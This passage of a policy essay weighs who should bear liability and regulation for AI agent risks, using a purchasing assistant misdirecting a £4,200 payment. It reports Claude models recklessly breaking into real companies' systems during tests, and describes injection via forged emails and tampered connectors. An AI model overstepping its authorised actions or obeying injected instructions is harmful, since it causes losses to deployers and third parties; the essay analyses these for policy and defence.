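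*Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this second point to separate error from malice. A designer can often prevent users' errors with little effort, because one change spares every user from having to be constantly careful. Malicious users are much harder to design against because they can adapt to each change, but they can easily refrain from misuse. Only part of this applies to indirect injection, because the forger can adapt but the purchasing assistant's owner cannot make the forger refrain.

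An attacker does not always relieve the manufacturer of liability either, as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive shows.

### Where the prediction fails

| Risk | Can people remove it? | Who mainly controls it? | Can an inspector check it directly? | Does it need an attacker? | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No, only reduce it | Developer | No, only sample it | Yes | Security advice to reduce and contain it |
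| Hallucination | No, only reduce it | Developer | No, only sample it | No | Accuracy duties, and liability after harm |
| Excessive permissions | Yes, the excess | Deployer | Yes | No | Specific limits on access |
| Supply-chain exposure | Partly | Deployer and supplier | Partly | Usually | Inventories, vetting and incident reports |

Although injection and hallucination match on three of the four points, security agencies lead on injection, while courts deal with much of the harm from hallucination. The presence of an attacker seems to matter more than the technical similarities. But excessive permissions can cause harm without an attacker, and security agencies give some of their most specific advice about them.

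Recklessness, a fifth risk, is a better test of the four criteria, because four criteria can easily be made to fit four risks. Claude models recklessly broke into real companies' systems during tests, although nobody had attacked the models. Recklessness matches hallucination on every criterion, so the criteria predict rules on quality and liability. But the six agencies' security guidance covers agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways, and the Frontier Model Forum also counts accidental harm from such actions as an agent security risk.

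A better criterion may be whether the harm comes from an unauthorised action or a false statement. Security teams already deal with unauthorised actions, whether by thieves or careless employees, and courts have long dealt with false statements. This would explain why excessive permissions and recklessness count as security problems even when there is no attacker. If the criterion is right, security rules will cover more hallucinations as agents begin to act on their own false answers.

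### The cheapest way to prevent each wrong payment

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. When any one of several parties could have prevented an accident alone, the court should therefore hold liable the one that could have done so at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). The parties could in theory agree on this beforehand, but the bargaining would cost too much.

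The rule can be applied to the four ways in which the purchasing assistant might send Harlow Paper's £4,200 to the wrong account.

- **Forged email:** The developer would have to make the model immune to injection. The company only has to tell the bank to pay approved accounts.
- **Invented account number:** The same bank rule stops the payment. So would a line of code that halts when the account field is empty.
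- **Harlow Plastics:** The company can require a matching open invoice. The developer does not know whom the company owes.
- **Malicious connector:** The bank rule works here too. But if an attacker has tampered with an honest vendor's connector, the vendor could have protected all its customers at once by securing its release process.

The company is therefore the least-cost avoider in at least three of the cases. A formula from the American judge Learned Hand gives the same result. Under it, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. If the bank rule costs £300 a year, and without it the company expects two wrong payments a year, or £8,400 in losses, then failing to adopt the rule would be negligent.

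A developer can do more than the example of one company suggests, however, because a better model can reduce losses at many companies at once. If 10,000 such companies had no bank rule, a model that halved their losses would save £42 million a year, but it would save nothing on payments to strangers if they all had the rule. Who the least-cost avoider is therefore depends on what precautions others have already taken. For some harms, such as a false answer to a customer, there may be no list to check, and both the developer and the company need to take care.

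Schäfer and Schönenberger show that liability rules work differently when both sides need to take care. If the developer always compensated the company in full, the company would have no financial reason to be careful. A fixed split weakens both sides' incentives. For example, a company that bears £250 of a £500 loss would not spend £300 to prevent it. Under a negligence rule, the developer takes reasonable care to avoid liability, and the company takes care because it bears the remaining loss.

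That works only if courts can define reasonable care, and there is no agreed standard for how often a hostile email may fool a model. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Professor Rizzo's argument that uncertainty makes efficiency an impossible goal for accident law. He prefers strict liability, which doesn't require a court to decide who could have avoided the harm more cheaply.

Scholars also disagree about who the least-cost avoider usually is. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that it is generally the developer, which chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. But he would hold responsible any user who understands the risk, such as a doctor who knows a tool's error rate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm using a general-purpose model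 is better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because the firm may have a dedicated compliance team.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the firm knows securities law and the developer knows about the training. Segal (2026) objects more fundamentally in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that the person closest to the harm, such as a doctor or loan officer, often looks like the least-cost avoider but cannot control the risks built into the system. He would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage those risks across many cases.

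A policy brief from interface, a think tank, draws a comparison with self-driving cars, for which British law shifts responsibility to manufacturers as drivers have less control of the vehicle. The comparison is imperfect for the purchasing assistant because, unlike a passenger who can't redesign the car, the company can still limit what its assistant may pay.

### Objections to dividing the duties

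Rules on access may weaken developers' incentive to improve their models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that a party with no liability will invest too little in preventing harm. If the company always pays for misdirected invoices, the developer loses little when its model acts on a forged email. Competition supplies some incentive, but only for improvements that customers can see. Leading models became much more resistant to prompt injection in 2026, even before the EU's requirements on resistance applied.

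Another objection is that deployers can't judge permissions without knowing how a model behaves. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limits and customers know how they will use the models, but neither group has the other's information. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks arise only when components interact.

The company needs this information to decide whether the assistant may pay regular suppliers without a clerk's approval. It can restrict payments to approved accounts without the information, because that rule applies whatever the model requests. Regulators could help by making deployers demand the information. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms.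 Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, whose actions are hard to predict.

Finally, if each risk has a separate owner, nobody may be responsible for failures that combine several risks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that each handle part of a task and together wrongly approve a payment. The fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error.

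The EU's AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that such rules spread responsibility from the provider to the deployer and the people who oversee the system. The last person in the chain may then take the blame. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a supervisor who approves the final step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty retrieval or memory system is not. For the purchasing assistant, that supervisor would be the clerk. The company could instead make one manager responsible for preventing payments to strangers, with authority over every team involved. That would close the gap inside the company but would not bind its suppliers.

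### One security framework or separate rules for AI

The six agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, partly because the boundary between AI risks and other risks is disappearing. The Frontier Model Forum replies that those frameworks were not designed for agents and notes that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014.

The Forum and the agencies disagree less about what to do. The Forum still recommends existing frameworks for infrastructure, while the agencies call for new evaluations specific to agents and warn that current lists of threats may miss some attacks on agents. Both positions fit within a single security programme that includes extra tests for model behaviour.

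The case for new rules is stronger outside cybersecurity regulation. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that existing regulation is based on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a regulated firm can understand and control its risks, that humans make the decisions, and that the firm can explain those decisions. They want regulation to cover suppliers as well as users, which would not always require an AI law. For example, Britain's Treasury can already designate a supplier for direct oversight if its failure could threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expect the major model developers to become candidates.

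Herbosch would instead adjust existing liability law. Under his proposal, courts could treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, for which an American producer is liable without proof of carelessness. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, as a way to govern AI development while preventive regulation remains weak. Courts can adapt liability law to harms that legislators did not predict, but it usually applies only after someone has suffered a loss.

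Existing security rules are adequate for most questions about access and components, where an AI-specific law would mainly duplicate them. The case for new rules is strongest where a deployer needs information that only the developer has, such as how often a model follows hostile instructions. Even there, another layer of regulation has a drawback. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that finds bias through monitoring required by its financial regulator. The finding could show that the bank has also breached the AI Act and data protection law, and the bank may then have to answer incompatible questions about the same system under those regimes.
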